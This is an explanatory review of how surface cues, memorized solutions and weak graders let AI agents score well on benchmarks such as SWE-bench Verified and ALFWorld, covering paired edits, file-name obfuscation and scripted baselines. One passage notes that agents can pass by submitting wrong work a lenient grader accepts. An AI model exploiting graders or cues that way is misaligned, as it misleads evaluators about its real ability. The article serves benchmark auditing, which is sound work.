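# Surface cues as shortcuts in AI agent benchmarks, and whether harder tasks remove them

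## Surface cues, shortcuts and the meanings of difficulty

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps, running commands or calling software tools, instead of giving a single reply. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check at the end of each. A high score should mean that the agent has some ability, such as finding and fixing bugs in a large program. But a task can contain a surface cue, which is a detail, such as a word, tag, list entry or format, that predicts the right action and has little to do with that ability. Researchers have begun to measure how much agents depend on surface cues, and whether harder tasks make them do so less.

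OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints a bug report about SymPy, an open-source mathematics library, titled "nthroot_mod function misses one root of x = 0 mod p". The function solves equations of the form xⁿ = a modulo p, but it fails to return the solution zero when p divides a. Suppose someone rewrites the report to describe the missing root without naming any function. The bug and its fix stay the same. An agent with the original report can find the right function in one command by searching the code for `nthroot_mod`. It needs no number theory to do this, though it will need some to write the fix. An agent with the rewritten report has to work out which part of a large library solves these equations. Two versions of a task that differ only in the cue, here the function's name, form a paired edit. If an agent succeeds less often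 without the cue, the cue's absence is the obvious explanation.

### The parts of a benchmark, and where cues get in

The SymPy report belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. Each task has the usual parts of an agent benchmark. The instruction is the text of the bug report. The environment is a copy of the project's code from before the developers fixed the fault. The tools let the agent read files, run commands and edit code. The grader is a program that decides whether an attempt passes. Here it runs tests that fail on the faulty code and should pass after the repair, plus tests that passed before and should still pass. The agent sees none of these tests. Graders usually look at the end state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which succeeds if the reservation exists in the database,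 whatever the agent claims in its closing message. The success rate is the share of attempts that pass, often over repeated trials because an agent's behavior can vary between them.

Instructions often contain cues. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*, found that more than half of the reports in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the same source, give identifying information about the code that needs changing, such as a file, class or function name. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues manually checked 251 patches from one GPT-4 agent and found that the report contained the complete solution in 32.67% of cases. The environment can also contain cues. A file name may resemble the wording of the report, so the agent can guess where to look before reading any code, and a tool's label may match a word in the request.

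A grader that accepts something trivial is a slightly different case, since the agent normally cannot see the grader. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried a program that returns only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and doing nothing counts as success on them. The program passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. A simple fixed program like this, called a scripted reference, shows how little ability a given score requires, which the success rate alone would not reveal.

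### Shortcut learning

The idea of shortcuts is older than language-model agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. In its toy example, a neural network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could classify these pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It learned position. An ordinary test set cannot reveal this, because it comes from the same source as the training pictures and position still works there. The network dropped to guessing only when the researchers moved the stars and moons to new places. Shape was the intended feature,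 the information the designers wanted success to depend on.

Whether a solution is a shortcut depends on which solution was intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is in the eye of the beholder. Developers name functions in bug reports to help whoever does the repair, so an agent does nothing wrong by searching for those names, as a human programmer would. The search becomes a shortcut when somebody cites the agent's score as evidence that it can find faults by reasoning about how the code fits together. For agents, then, a shortcut is any way of succeeding that relies on a surface cue or an easier route and skips the ability that the benchmark's designers set out to measure.

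The classic case in language research is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true, makes it false, or leaves the matter open. For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that treated each hypothesis as a collection of words and word pairs. It never saw a premise, so it could not do inference. It still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two MultiNLI test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Researchers now use such partial-input baselines, systems that see only part of each task,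 to audit other benchmarks.

The classifier succeeded because crowd workers wrote in predictable ways. They often contradicted a premise by using "nobody" or "never", or by saying that someone was asleep. They wrote sentences that had to be true by replacing a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal". They wrote sentences that could be either true or false by adding a purpose or a cause, which made the sentences longer. No single word explains much of the classifier's success, because even the most predictive words are rather rare.

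Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items by whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and ran three full inference models on both groups. On SNLI, the best model scored 93.4% on the items the classifier had solved and 72.7% on the rest. The cues had evidently raised its overall score of 86.5%, although 72.7% is still far above guessing, and those items may contain cues that a word-counting classifier misses. The researchers named the second group "Hard", which can mislead, because it means only that one cue-following classifier failed on those items, and people may find them easy.

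Keeping only the "Hard" items also fails to rid the dataset of cues. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word in the other two classes, where it becomes a cue for those classes instead. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not obviously help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on items written by language models.

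That classifier learned its cues from labelled examples of the dataset that supplied the test, but an agent often has no such training before it attempts a benchmark. Any shortcuts it uses must then come from habits it already has, and language models do seem to have some. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took inference items and added an irrelevant truism with a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis. The correct label stays the same, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell less, from 81.3% to 58.3%. Some of the loss may simply be confusion at an odd sentence, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

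### Cues, memory and weak graders

An agent can score above its ability by following a cue in the input or by recalling the answer from its training. It can also do so, intentionally or not, by submitting wrong work that the grader accepts.

Memorization is a serious problem for SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and their solutions are public. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the identifier of a task from Django, a web framework, and a fragment of the bug report, "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". GPT-5.2 named the faulty method, `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, which the fragment had left out, as well as the file and the condition that the developers had added. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for another task, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

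Memorization complicates the paired edit. Taking a name out of a report removes the cue, but an agent that remembers the task can supply the name itself, so the edit doesn't change its score even though it never reasoned about the code. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a check that researchers can run before the edit. They give the model the task's identifier and then the report piece by piece, from broad to specific, but no access to the code. They record whether the model can already recall the affected files, the logic of the repair or the patch itself.

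Weak graders can inflate scores substantially. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026) lower the SWE-bench Verified score of one simple agent built on Gemini 3 Pro from 74.2% to 56.8%. Graders can also be too strict, which makes a faulty task look difficult. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In the `nthroot_mod` task, for example, the tests cover two further faults that the bug report never mentions, so models often make the described repair and still fail. When tests require unstated details, success can also be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them used knowledge of Django's release notes to supply a parameter that the bug report does not specify.

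### What "difficult" can mean

Human difficulty is how often people fail a task, or how long it takes them. By this measure SWE-bench Verified is fairly easy, because Epoch AI estimates that most of its problems would take a human engineer less than an hour. Structural difficulty comes from the task's design, such as the number of steps, clues or possibilities to search. Realised difficulty is the work a given agent has to do to succeed, allowing for any shortcut it finds.

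The structural difficulty of a task predicts fairly well whether an agent will solve it. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 programming tasks that an agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted about five times each on average. They computed 54 features of the report, the project and the developers' own repair, and trained statistical models to predict the agent's success from these features alone. The predictions reached an AUC of 0.863, which means they rank a task the agent solved above one it did not about 86% of the time. The strongest predictors were how scattered the repair was and how large the project was.

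Difficulty for humans is a less reliable guide to what an agent will find hard. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes a task labelled as taking under 15 minutes, which required a one-line fix to the function `_get_timezone_name`. The model went to a different function, `_prepare_tzname_delta`, and failed.

The number of files that agents open shows a gap between structural and realised difficulty. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes with a whole project, so it seems to require searching a large body of code and tracing how its parts interact. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) logged what agents read and found that GPT-5 inspected a single file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved. That alone does not prove a shortcut, because more than 80% of these tasks need changes to only one file, and an agent that opens the right one at once may simply be skilled.

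Li and colleagues therefore altered the projects so that they behaved exactly as before but contained fewer local cues. They renamed the file that needed repair and added near-copies beside it, routed imports through chains of intermediate files, and moved constants into separate data files. Across eight models, the average success rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Each change also lowered success on its own. It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from lost cues, because the import chains and near-copies also create extra work. The eight models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all of them are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

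### Two rival hypotheses

A designer who worries about cues might make the tasks harder, on the hypothesis that hard tasks leave no room for cues. A cue typically gives away one step, and a long task has many. If following cues gets each step right 60% of the time, an agent that does nothing else will complete a ten-step task about 0.6% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues report something similar in education, where rote learning works in multiple-choice exams but typically fails in essays. But essays differ from multiple-choice questions in format as well as difficulty, so it is not clear which explains the difference in results.

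The rival hypothesis is that hard tasks make agents more likely to rely on an easy cue. Geirhos and colleagues argue that neural networks learn whatever solution is easiest for them, which depends on how well a feature predicts the answer and how readily the network can pick it up. Making the intended solution longer doesn't make the cue any harder to use. The ten-step calculation also assumes that the agent needs a new cue at every step. If one cue lets the agent skip all ten, the task's length doesn't prevent the shortcut. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark builders to look for agents that succeed only on the difficult tasks, since this may be a sign of shortcuts.

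Older work on model size bears on the dispute indirectly, since a larger model should find the same task easier, but the findings conflict. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, reviewed comparisons in which the larger versions of early language models depended less on spurious patterns. Yuan and colleagues, however, found larger models more prone to shortcuts when the prompt did not ask for reasoning. The difficulty of a benchmark for models also changes quickly. OpenAI reported that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which its designers built around longer and more realistic tasks than those of SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

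The two hypotheses predict opposite results for paired edits at several levels of difficulty. As tasks get harder, the gap between the scores with and without the cue should shrink if hard tasks leave no room for cues, and grow if hard tasks make cues more attractive. But the gap can also shrink because both scores are close to zero, which is called a floor effect. Suppose that removing a cue lowers the score from 60% to 40% on easy tasks and from 6% to 4% on hard ones. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 2, but removing the cue eliminates a third of the successes in both cases.

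## Finding code when the bug report names it

Fixing a bug requires finding the code that causes it, a step researchers call code localization. The agent receives a bug report and a repository (the folder holding all of a project's code) and returns a list of the files or functions that need changing. The grader compares this list with what the project's developers changed to fix the bug. A name in the report can make localization trivial, as with `nthroot_mod`, and over half of the reports in SWE-bench Lite contain one.

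*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) reprints a typical bug report about scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user passed the argument `store_cv_values` to `RidgeClassifierCV` and got an error because the class does not accept it. The report includes the few lines of code that trigger the error. A search for `class RidgeClassifierCV` finds the definition that needs the new argument.

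A text search with no language model behind it already does fairly well on such reports. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LocAgent*, tested BM25, an old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They used 274 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, leaving out those in which the developers changed no existing function. BM25 ranked the right file first in 38.69% of the tasks and in the top five in 61.68%. (If the developers changed several files, all of them had to be in the top five.)

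LocAgent is an agent with three tools, which look up keywords, follow links in the code such as function calls and imports, and retrieve the full text of a function or file. The agent is prompted to start by extracting keywords from the report. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, it ranked every changed file in its top five in 94.16% of the tasks. The researchers also removed tools one at a time from a version that ran on a small fine-tuned model. Removing the link-following tool lowered accuracy from 88.32% to 86.13%, while removing the keyword tool lowered it to 68.98%. Finding the right file evidently depended more on looking up words than on following links in the code.

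A name in a bug report helps less when the code it refers to is further from the fault. Chen, Tang and colleagues counted the links between the functions that a report mentions and the functions that the developers changed. Every method they tested did worse as the number of links grew, though the agents declined less than the simpler tools.

### Queries without names

To test how such tools would do with no names to look up, Xu and colleagues wrote 25 queries that describe code only by its structure, such as how deeply its loops are nested or which errors it raises. They put each query to nine Python repositories from SWE-bench Lite, with small adjustments so that every query had at least one match. The resulting 225-item benchmark is called KA-LogicQuery, where KA stands for "keyword-agnostic".

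One query asks for all functions that have more than 15 parameters and are not `__init__` methods, which Python runs when it creates an object. Two functions in Astropy, an astronomy library, qualify: `convolve_fft`, with 19 parameters, and `_verify_keywords`, with 17. A programmer could check any function in seconds, but nothing in the query resembles either name, and a search for "parameters" would return matches from all over the library.

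To make the answer key, Xu and colleagues had several coding agents, running on models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, search for matches. They pooled the results, and two of the researchers checked each candidate against the query. This should keep wrong answers out of the key, but it can't add a match that every agent missed.

The table compares four tools on the two benchmarks. SweRank uses trained models to rank code by its similarity to the report. Agentless is a fixed pipeline that picks files from the folder tree, then functions within them. Xu and colleagues built LogicLoc for the new queries. The Agentless and LocAgent figures, and LogicLoc's figure on SWE-bench Lite, are from runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

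| Tool | SWE-bench Lite: every changed file in the top five | KA-LogicQuery: every matching file returned | KA-LogicQuery: at least one matching file returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SweRank (large version) | 95.99% | 4.44% | 23.56% |
| Agentless | 79.56% | 12.00% | 34.22% |
| LocAgent | 94.16% | 22.22% | 54.67% |
| LogicLoc | 81.02% | 68.44% | about 90% |

LocAgent did even worse when it had to return the exact functions. It found all of them for only 11.73% of the queries, whereas on SWE-bench Lite its top five included every changed function for 73.36% of the tasks.

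Xu and colleagues also made a variant in which they altered the queries for one repository so that nothing in it matched and the correct response was an empty list. The older tools still returned candidates, while LogicLoc reported no match for over 70% of the queries. The older tools failed partly because their makers designed them for bug reports, where there is nearly always something to find.

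### How LogicLoc answers the queries

LogicLoc does not ask the language model to read through the repository. A conventional program first parses the code and records facts about it, such as each function's name, file, line and number of parameters, and which functions call which. The language model then translates the query into Datalog, a logic programming language whose rules derive new facts from recorded ones. In simplified form, the rule for the example is:

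```
LargeFunction(name, file, line) :-
    function_definition(name, file, line, params),
    params > 15,
    name != "__init__".
```

The rule selects every function that the records list with more than 15 parameters and a name other than `__init__`. A Datalog engine applies it to every function in the repository, so it finds every match in the records. If a rule returns nothing, LogicLoc tries versions with one condition loosened or removed. A version that returns results shows which condition was responsible, and the model can then decide whether to revise the rule. Finally, the model reads the candidates' code and checks it against the query.

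LogicLoc works less well on ordinary bug reports. A report that logins fail, for example, describes a symptom, and to write a useful rule the model still has to guess what the programmers called the code that handles logins. On SWE-bench Lite, LogicLoc scores 81.02% when any of the first five candidates can count, well below LocAgent's 94.16%. This comparison is a little unfair because LogicLoc returns only about two candidates per report, so it rarely uses all five places. When only the first candidate counts, the gap is smaller, at 72.26% against 77.74%.

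### Why the scores fall

Xu and colleagues conclude that the older tools rely on matching words and reason poorly about code. The tools' scores fell sharply, but removing the names was not the only change.

One difference is that the scoring is harsher on KA-LogicQuery than on SWE-bench Lite. A SWE-bench Lite task has 1.15 correct locations on average, so finding one usually means finding them all. A KA-LogicQuery item can have many, and a tool that misses one of them fails. LocAgent found at least one correct file for 54.67% of the KA-LogicQuery queries. Its score on SWE-bench Lite by this more lenient measure would be at least 94.16%, so the drop is at least 39 points, compared with 72 by the strict measure. The comparison is still not quite equal, because finding one correct file is easier when there are several.

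The task also differs because a bug report describes what went wrong without identifying the cause, whereas a structural query states exactly which code to return. LocAgent has no query language for such requests. None of its three tools can list functions by their number of parameters, so it would have to look through the code piece by piece. When the researchers removed LogicLoc's error checks and its feedback on empty rules, it still found every correct function for 44% of a subset of 25 queries. LocAgent, using the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, managed 11.73% on the full set. Much of LogicLoc's advantage therefore seems to come from simply being able to run a query.

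A present-day agent that can run Python could write a short script to count the parameters of every function. Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) saw similar behavior on ordinary issues in *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, a Python session as its only way to explore a repository. Adding purpose-built search and reading tools improved results only slightly, and the gain was not statistically significant, because without them the model wrote equivalent code itself. Xu and colleagues used newer models to prepare the answer key but published no scores for them, so it is unclear how hard KA-LogicQuery would be for a current agent.

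Comparing each bug report with a copy that differs only in having the identifiers removed would be a cleaner test. Xu and colleagues mention a preliminary study in which they removed the identifiers and saw a "catastrophic decline" in all three types of tool they examined, but they give no figures.

### Hiding the file names

Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*. They took 193 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and replaced every file and folder name with a meaningless label, leaving the bug reports and file contents unchanged. The table gives the number of tasks in which each system's first choice was a file the developers had changed.

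| System | Model | Original file names | Meaningless file names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 135 | 0 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 143 | 131 |
| Agent with search and reading tools | GPT-4.1-mini | 142 | 92 |
| Agent with search and reading tools | gpt-6.1-sol | 188 | 188 |

Agentless chooses from the folder tree before it reads any code, so without file names it has no basis for choosing. Moatless, which relies more on searching the code itself, lost little. GPT-4.1-mini lost about 26 percentage points, while the much stronger gpt-6.1-sol lost nothing. Technical errors cut some of GPT-4.1-mini's runs short, but Chen, Lao and colleagues calculate that its loss would be at least 13 points even if all of those runs had turned out in the most favorable way.

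That last result is good evidence that a strong current model does not need informative file names, but it does not show that the model can find the code without any names. If a bug report mentions `RidgeClassifierCV`, the class still has that name in the code, so the model can search for it as easily as before. The model may also remember some of these public bugs and their fixes.

The same researchers show that an ordinary score can hide a model's reliance on file names. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, to rank candidate files. The first saw each file's name and its first 50 lines, while the second saw only the name. With the original names, the first scored 57.0% and the second 55.7%. With meaningless names, they scored 39.7% and 0.3%. The researchers also swapped the names of the correct file and a random wrong one. A version that saw code then switched to the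 wrong file in 63.4% of the cases it had previously gotten right. Training on examples with shuffled names cut this to 1.1%.

Real names are seldom as misleading as swapped ones. For 862 issues from another benchmark, the researchers showed the correct file under the earliest name in the project's history, and accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. The stress tests therefore measure how much a model depends on names, but they exaggerate how much that dependence would reduce accuracy in everyday use.

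The newer models also tended to lose a smaller share of their original successes in the altered projects that Li and colleagues built for RepoMirage. GPT-4.1 lost 52.6%, compared with 24.6% for GPT-5 and 16.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The report without the code

Liang and colleagues gave models only the text of a bug report and the name of the repository, with no code or list of files, and asked for the path of the file to change. This is a partial-input baseline, like the classifier that was not given the premise. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

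Cues in the text and memory can each explain part of this. The scikit-learn report, for example, contains the line `from sklearn import linear_model`, which shows which part of the library to look in. To separate the effects of cues and memory, Liang and colleagues collected 245 similar tasks from seven popular projects that are not in SWE-bench, including NumPy and PyTorch. The best accuracy on these tasks was 53%. The difference suggests that models remember something specific to the SWE-bench tasks or projects, unless the new reports contain fewer clues. But 53% is still high for a model that cannot see the code, and it probably comes from general familiarity with famous projects combined with the names in the reports.

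Liang and colleagues also computed a score that excludes reports containing a file path or an import statement. This filter doesn't remove all names. A report that mentions `RidgeClassifierCV` in an ordinary sentence would pass, and a model that knows scikit-learn could still work out the file.

Explicit hints about the repair also seem to matter. *BenchChecker* examined 25 tasks that models had failed to solve and whose repairs they had not seen before, and none of the reports contained an explicit hint at the solution. However, 15 of the repairs involved several files, which alone could explain many of the failures.

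### Shorter requests

People who use coding agents rarely write reports as detailed as those in the benchmarks. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 718 opening requests from real sessions and found that 88% only stated the problem or wish, sometimes with minor extras such as a link. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were that sparse. The researchers rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks in the style of real requests, keeping the repository and tests unchanged, and ran seven models on both versions.

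All seven solved fewer tasks from the short requests, with an average loss of 6.4 percentage points. The best of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average loss was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for requests for new features (3.7 points).

The agents seem to have done worse mostly because they didn't know what a correct repair had to achieve, which any programmer would need to know. Lost names are probably not the main reason, since the rewriting preserved file paths and error messages in the parts of a report it kept. In tests with four of the models, Kim and colleagues also removed one kind of information at a time from the bug reports. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's system and other background lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total, even though reproduction steps often contain code full of names. Removing the description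 of what the program should have done lowered scores by another 8.0 points. The study did not include the strongest models of its time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Newer benchmarks

LocAgent's score of 94.16% on SWE-bench Lite carries over only partly to other collections of issues. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 83.39% on Loc-Bench, which its makers built with bug reports from after October 2024 to limit memorization. This score again requires every changed file to be in the top five. *A Benchmark for Localizing Code and Non-Code Issues in Software Projects* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports only 35.2% for LocAgent on MULocBench, a more varied set from 46 popular Python projects. The paper compares this with LocAgent's results on SWE-bench Lite, but the MULocBench run used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Sonnet used for the 94.16%.

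BM25 uses no language model, so that problem doesn't affect its results. It ranked the right file first in 38.69% of SWE-bench Lite tasks but only 9.4% of MULocBench tasks. This suggests that the reports in SWE-bench Lite share unusually many words with the code that needs changing. Part of the difference may come from repairs that span several files, which a single top-ranked file can't cover. Zhang and colleagues found that LocAgent did best, at 54%, on questions about how to use the software, and suggest that people describe such problems more concretely.

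Naming a single file in a bug report should help less on SWE-bench Pro, because most of its tasks involve several files. Fattha and colleagues found that 86% of its 731 public tasks require changes to more than one file, compared with 14% in SWE-bench Verified. For those tasks, a report that names one file gives only part of the answer. They tested how well models find the files to change on 105 multi-file issues from three of the projects in SWE-bench Pro, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed files and wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.199 from the report alone and 0.677 when it could explore the repository through Python. OpenAI's Codex agent, with a larger model, scored 0.751. At least for a small model, the report and whatever the model remembers are far from enough to locate the files in these issues.

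None of these studies counts how often the reports in SWE-bench Pro name the files or functions to change, so it is unclear whether such names are rarer there than in SWE-bench Lite. The task descriptions in SWE-bench Pro are still detailed compared with real requests.

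## Household tasks solved from the list of allowed actions

In ALFWorld, a popular benchmark of simulated housework, a cue appears in what the environment sends the agent at every step, rather than in the instruction, as a function name in a bug report does. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned 120 simulated kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms into text games. Each room has receptacles, such as cabinets, drawers and a fridge, that can hold objects. At the start, the agent learns which receptacles the room has but not what is in them. To find out, it has to go to one, open it if necessary, and read the observation, a sentence or two about what is there. If an action fails, the observation is "Nothing happens."

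There are six types of task. The agent may have to put an object somewhere, do so after cleaning, heating or cooling it, put two objects somewhere, or examine an object under a lamp. Researchers usually test agents on 134 "unseen" games, set in rooms that do not occur in training, and 140 "seen" games, set in rooms from training with the objects rearranged.

Many agents also receive a list of the actions the game will currently accept. The prompt in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) contains the observation, followed by this list and an instruction to choose from it. The list can be long, with 29 entries at one step logged in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026). Shridhar and colleagues had tried such lists but abandoned them because their agents quickly overfitted and then solved no tasks in the visual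 version of the same rooms.

### A script that solves every unseen game

For *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote Patrol, a simple program with no language model, and ran it on ALFWorld. Patrol first counts how often each kind of object lies in each kind of receptacle in the training games, then uses the counts to set a search order for every object.

One of the unseen tasks is "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet". Patrol uses its table to choose where to look, which in this case is the cabinets, starting with cabinet 6. It opens each cabinet if it is closed and checks only whether it contains a bowl. It finds none in cabinets 6 and 5, then finds one in cabinet 4. Patrol then follows a fixed routine for cleaning tasks, in which it takes the object, cleans it and puts it in its destination. The whole task takes ten steps.

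Patrol solves all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of the 140 seen ones. The benchmark's hand-written expert program solves only 90.3% of the unseen games and 83.6% of the seen ones, even though it can consult the game's hidden records of where everything is. In one of Patrol's two failures, it needed a ladle that was on the dining table, but its fixed search order put the table after 27 cabinets, and it ran out of its 50 steps.

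Patrol's result shows that a perfect score requires very little observation. The tasks may still be hard for a model that has to work out the routines itself, because Chen and Chen programmed the routine for each type of task by hand. The tasks have several stages, and a routine can cover all of them except the search, which can't be skipped. When Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent that received no feedback, it solved no tasks.

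### How the list gives the fact away

The list of allowed actions also contains the one fact that Patrol needs. The game offers `take bowl 1 from cabinet 4` only if the agent is at cabinet 4 and the bowl is there to take. An agent can therefore find the bowl by scanning the list for "take bowl", without reading any observations. Chen and Chen tested this with a second version of Patrol that reads only the list, and it also solves every unseen game.

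They then added false entries to the list of allowed actions, so that at every receptacle it included taking the object the task asked for. If the task asked for a bowl, the version that reads the list found a "take bowl" entry at the first receptacle it visited, whether or not a bowl was there. Its success rate fell to 18.7%, and to zero on heating tasks and tasks with two objects. The version that reads the observations still solved every task.

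Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, had noticed the same kind of leak in older text adventures, where the option "unlock box" reveals that there is a locked box. They trained a small neural network on twelve such games with lists of valid actions. When they replaced every observation and action with an arbitrary code, its average score did not fall (21% of the maximum before, 25% after). But the network trained and played on the same game, so it could memorize which codes led to points, whereas Patrol works in rooms that were not in its training data.

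### Editing one channel at a time

A language model that solves ALFWorld tasks may use the observations, the list of allowed actions or both, and its success rate can't show which. Chen and Chen's evaluation protocol, LOOKOUT, is meant to find out by combining scripted references such as Patrol with tests that edit single steps or change whole games for agents.

The single-step tests start from 1,376 situations in games that the expert program solved. Chen and Chen edit each one so that a different action becomes correct. They add the wanted object to a receptacle that lacks it, remove it from one that has it, report a successful action as "Nothing happens.", or describe a closed receptacle as open and empty. They make each edit in the observation alone, in the list alone, or in both. These are paired edits, and the measure of their effect is called responsiveness:

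R = s × [P(A | edited input) − P(A | original input)]

Here A is the action whose correctness the edit changes, and P is the probability that the agent chooses it, estimated from eight samples. The sign s is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if it should make A less likely. If an agent takes a bowl in none of eight samples before the researchers add one to the cabinet, and in six of eight afterwards, its responsiveness is 0.75. An agent that ignores the edit scores 0. If an agent reads only the list, editing the list alone should affect it about as much as editing both.

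In the whole-game tests, Chen and Chen blank every observation, add the false entries to the list, or do both. They also make 30% of the agent's manipulations (such as taking or cleaning an object) fail silently, or add a true or false hint about where the object is.

They tested six open models from the Qwen2.5 family. Two were general-purpose models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other four had further training on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives rewards for success. The strongest, GiGPO-7B, is named after the training method in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), where a 7B model reached 90.8%. The table gives success rates on the unseen games for five of the six models.

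| Agent | Unchanged | Observations blanked | False list entries | Both | Silent failures | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general-purpose | 18.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.2% | 10.4% | 3.0% |
| PPO-1.5B | 50.7% | 25.4% | 42.5% | 9.7% | 41.8% | 34.3% |
| GRPO-1.5B | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% | 67.2% | 61.9% |
| GiGPO-7B | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% | 87.3% | 64.9% |

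GiGPO-7B still solves 74.6% of the games without any observations. But it does not depend entirely on the list of allowed actions, since false entries in the list lower its success rate by only 8 points. Its success rate collapses only when both the observations and the list are degraded, so it can evidently use either one. In the single-step tests, it responds more to the observation (0.50) than to the list (0.25). GiGPO-1.5B responds more to the list (0.44) than to the observation (0.24).

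The agents respond little to whether their actions worked. When Chen and Chen told GiGPO-7B that a successful action had failed, its responsiveness was 0.03. In the games with silent failures, it repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of those games, because it detected the failure later, when the next action it needed was not allowed. Patrol has the same weakness, and silent failures cut its success further, to 33.6%. Adding a rule to repeat any action that returns "Nothing happens." restores it to 100%.

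When given a false hint, GiGPO-7B went to the named receptacle first in every game. This was sensible, but checking one wrong place should take only a few of the 50 steps, so the 27-point loss suggests that the agent has trouble resuming its search afterwards.

Removing the list altogether takes away more than the cue, because the list also supplies the exact names that the game accepts. GiGPO-7B, for example, writes "coffee table 1" where the game expects "coffeetable 1". Partly for this reason, all six models solve nothing without the list. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, found a similar drop with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Its success rate fell from 11.5% to 0.02%, and 98% of its steps failed to produce a valid action.

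### Not perceiving, or never having met the problem

Chen and Chen tested only a few small models, running each once per game with the prompt it was trained on. Agents trained without the list of allowed actions, or by imitating expert games, may use their input differently. ALFWorld places objects in similar ways across rooms, so a script like Patrol would do worse on a benchmark with more varied placement.

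A more serious limit is that false list entries and silent failures never occur in training, so an agent may fail these tests either because it can't use the observation or because it has never encountered such disturbances. Chen and Chen suggest training a control agent on games that include them. If that agent passes the tests, the original agents mainly lacked exposure, and if it still fails, the problem is more likely to be perception. The training could also teach a new routine, such as retrying after every failure, so it would be wise to leave one kind of disturbance out of training and test on it.

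The result with blanked observations doesn't have this problem. Blank observations are also unfamiliar to the agent, but unfamiliarity would normally lower its score, and GiGPO-7B still succeeded in 74.6% of the games.

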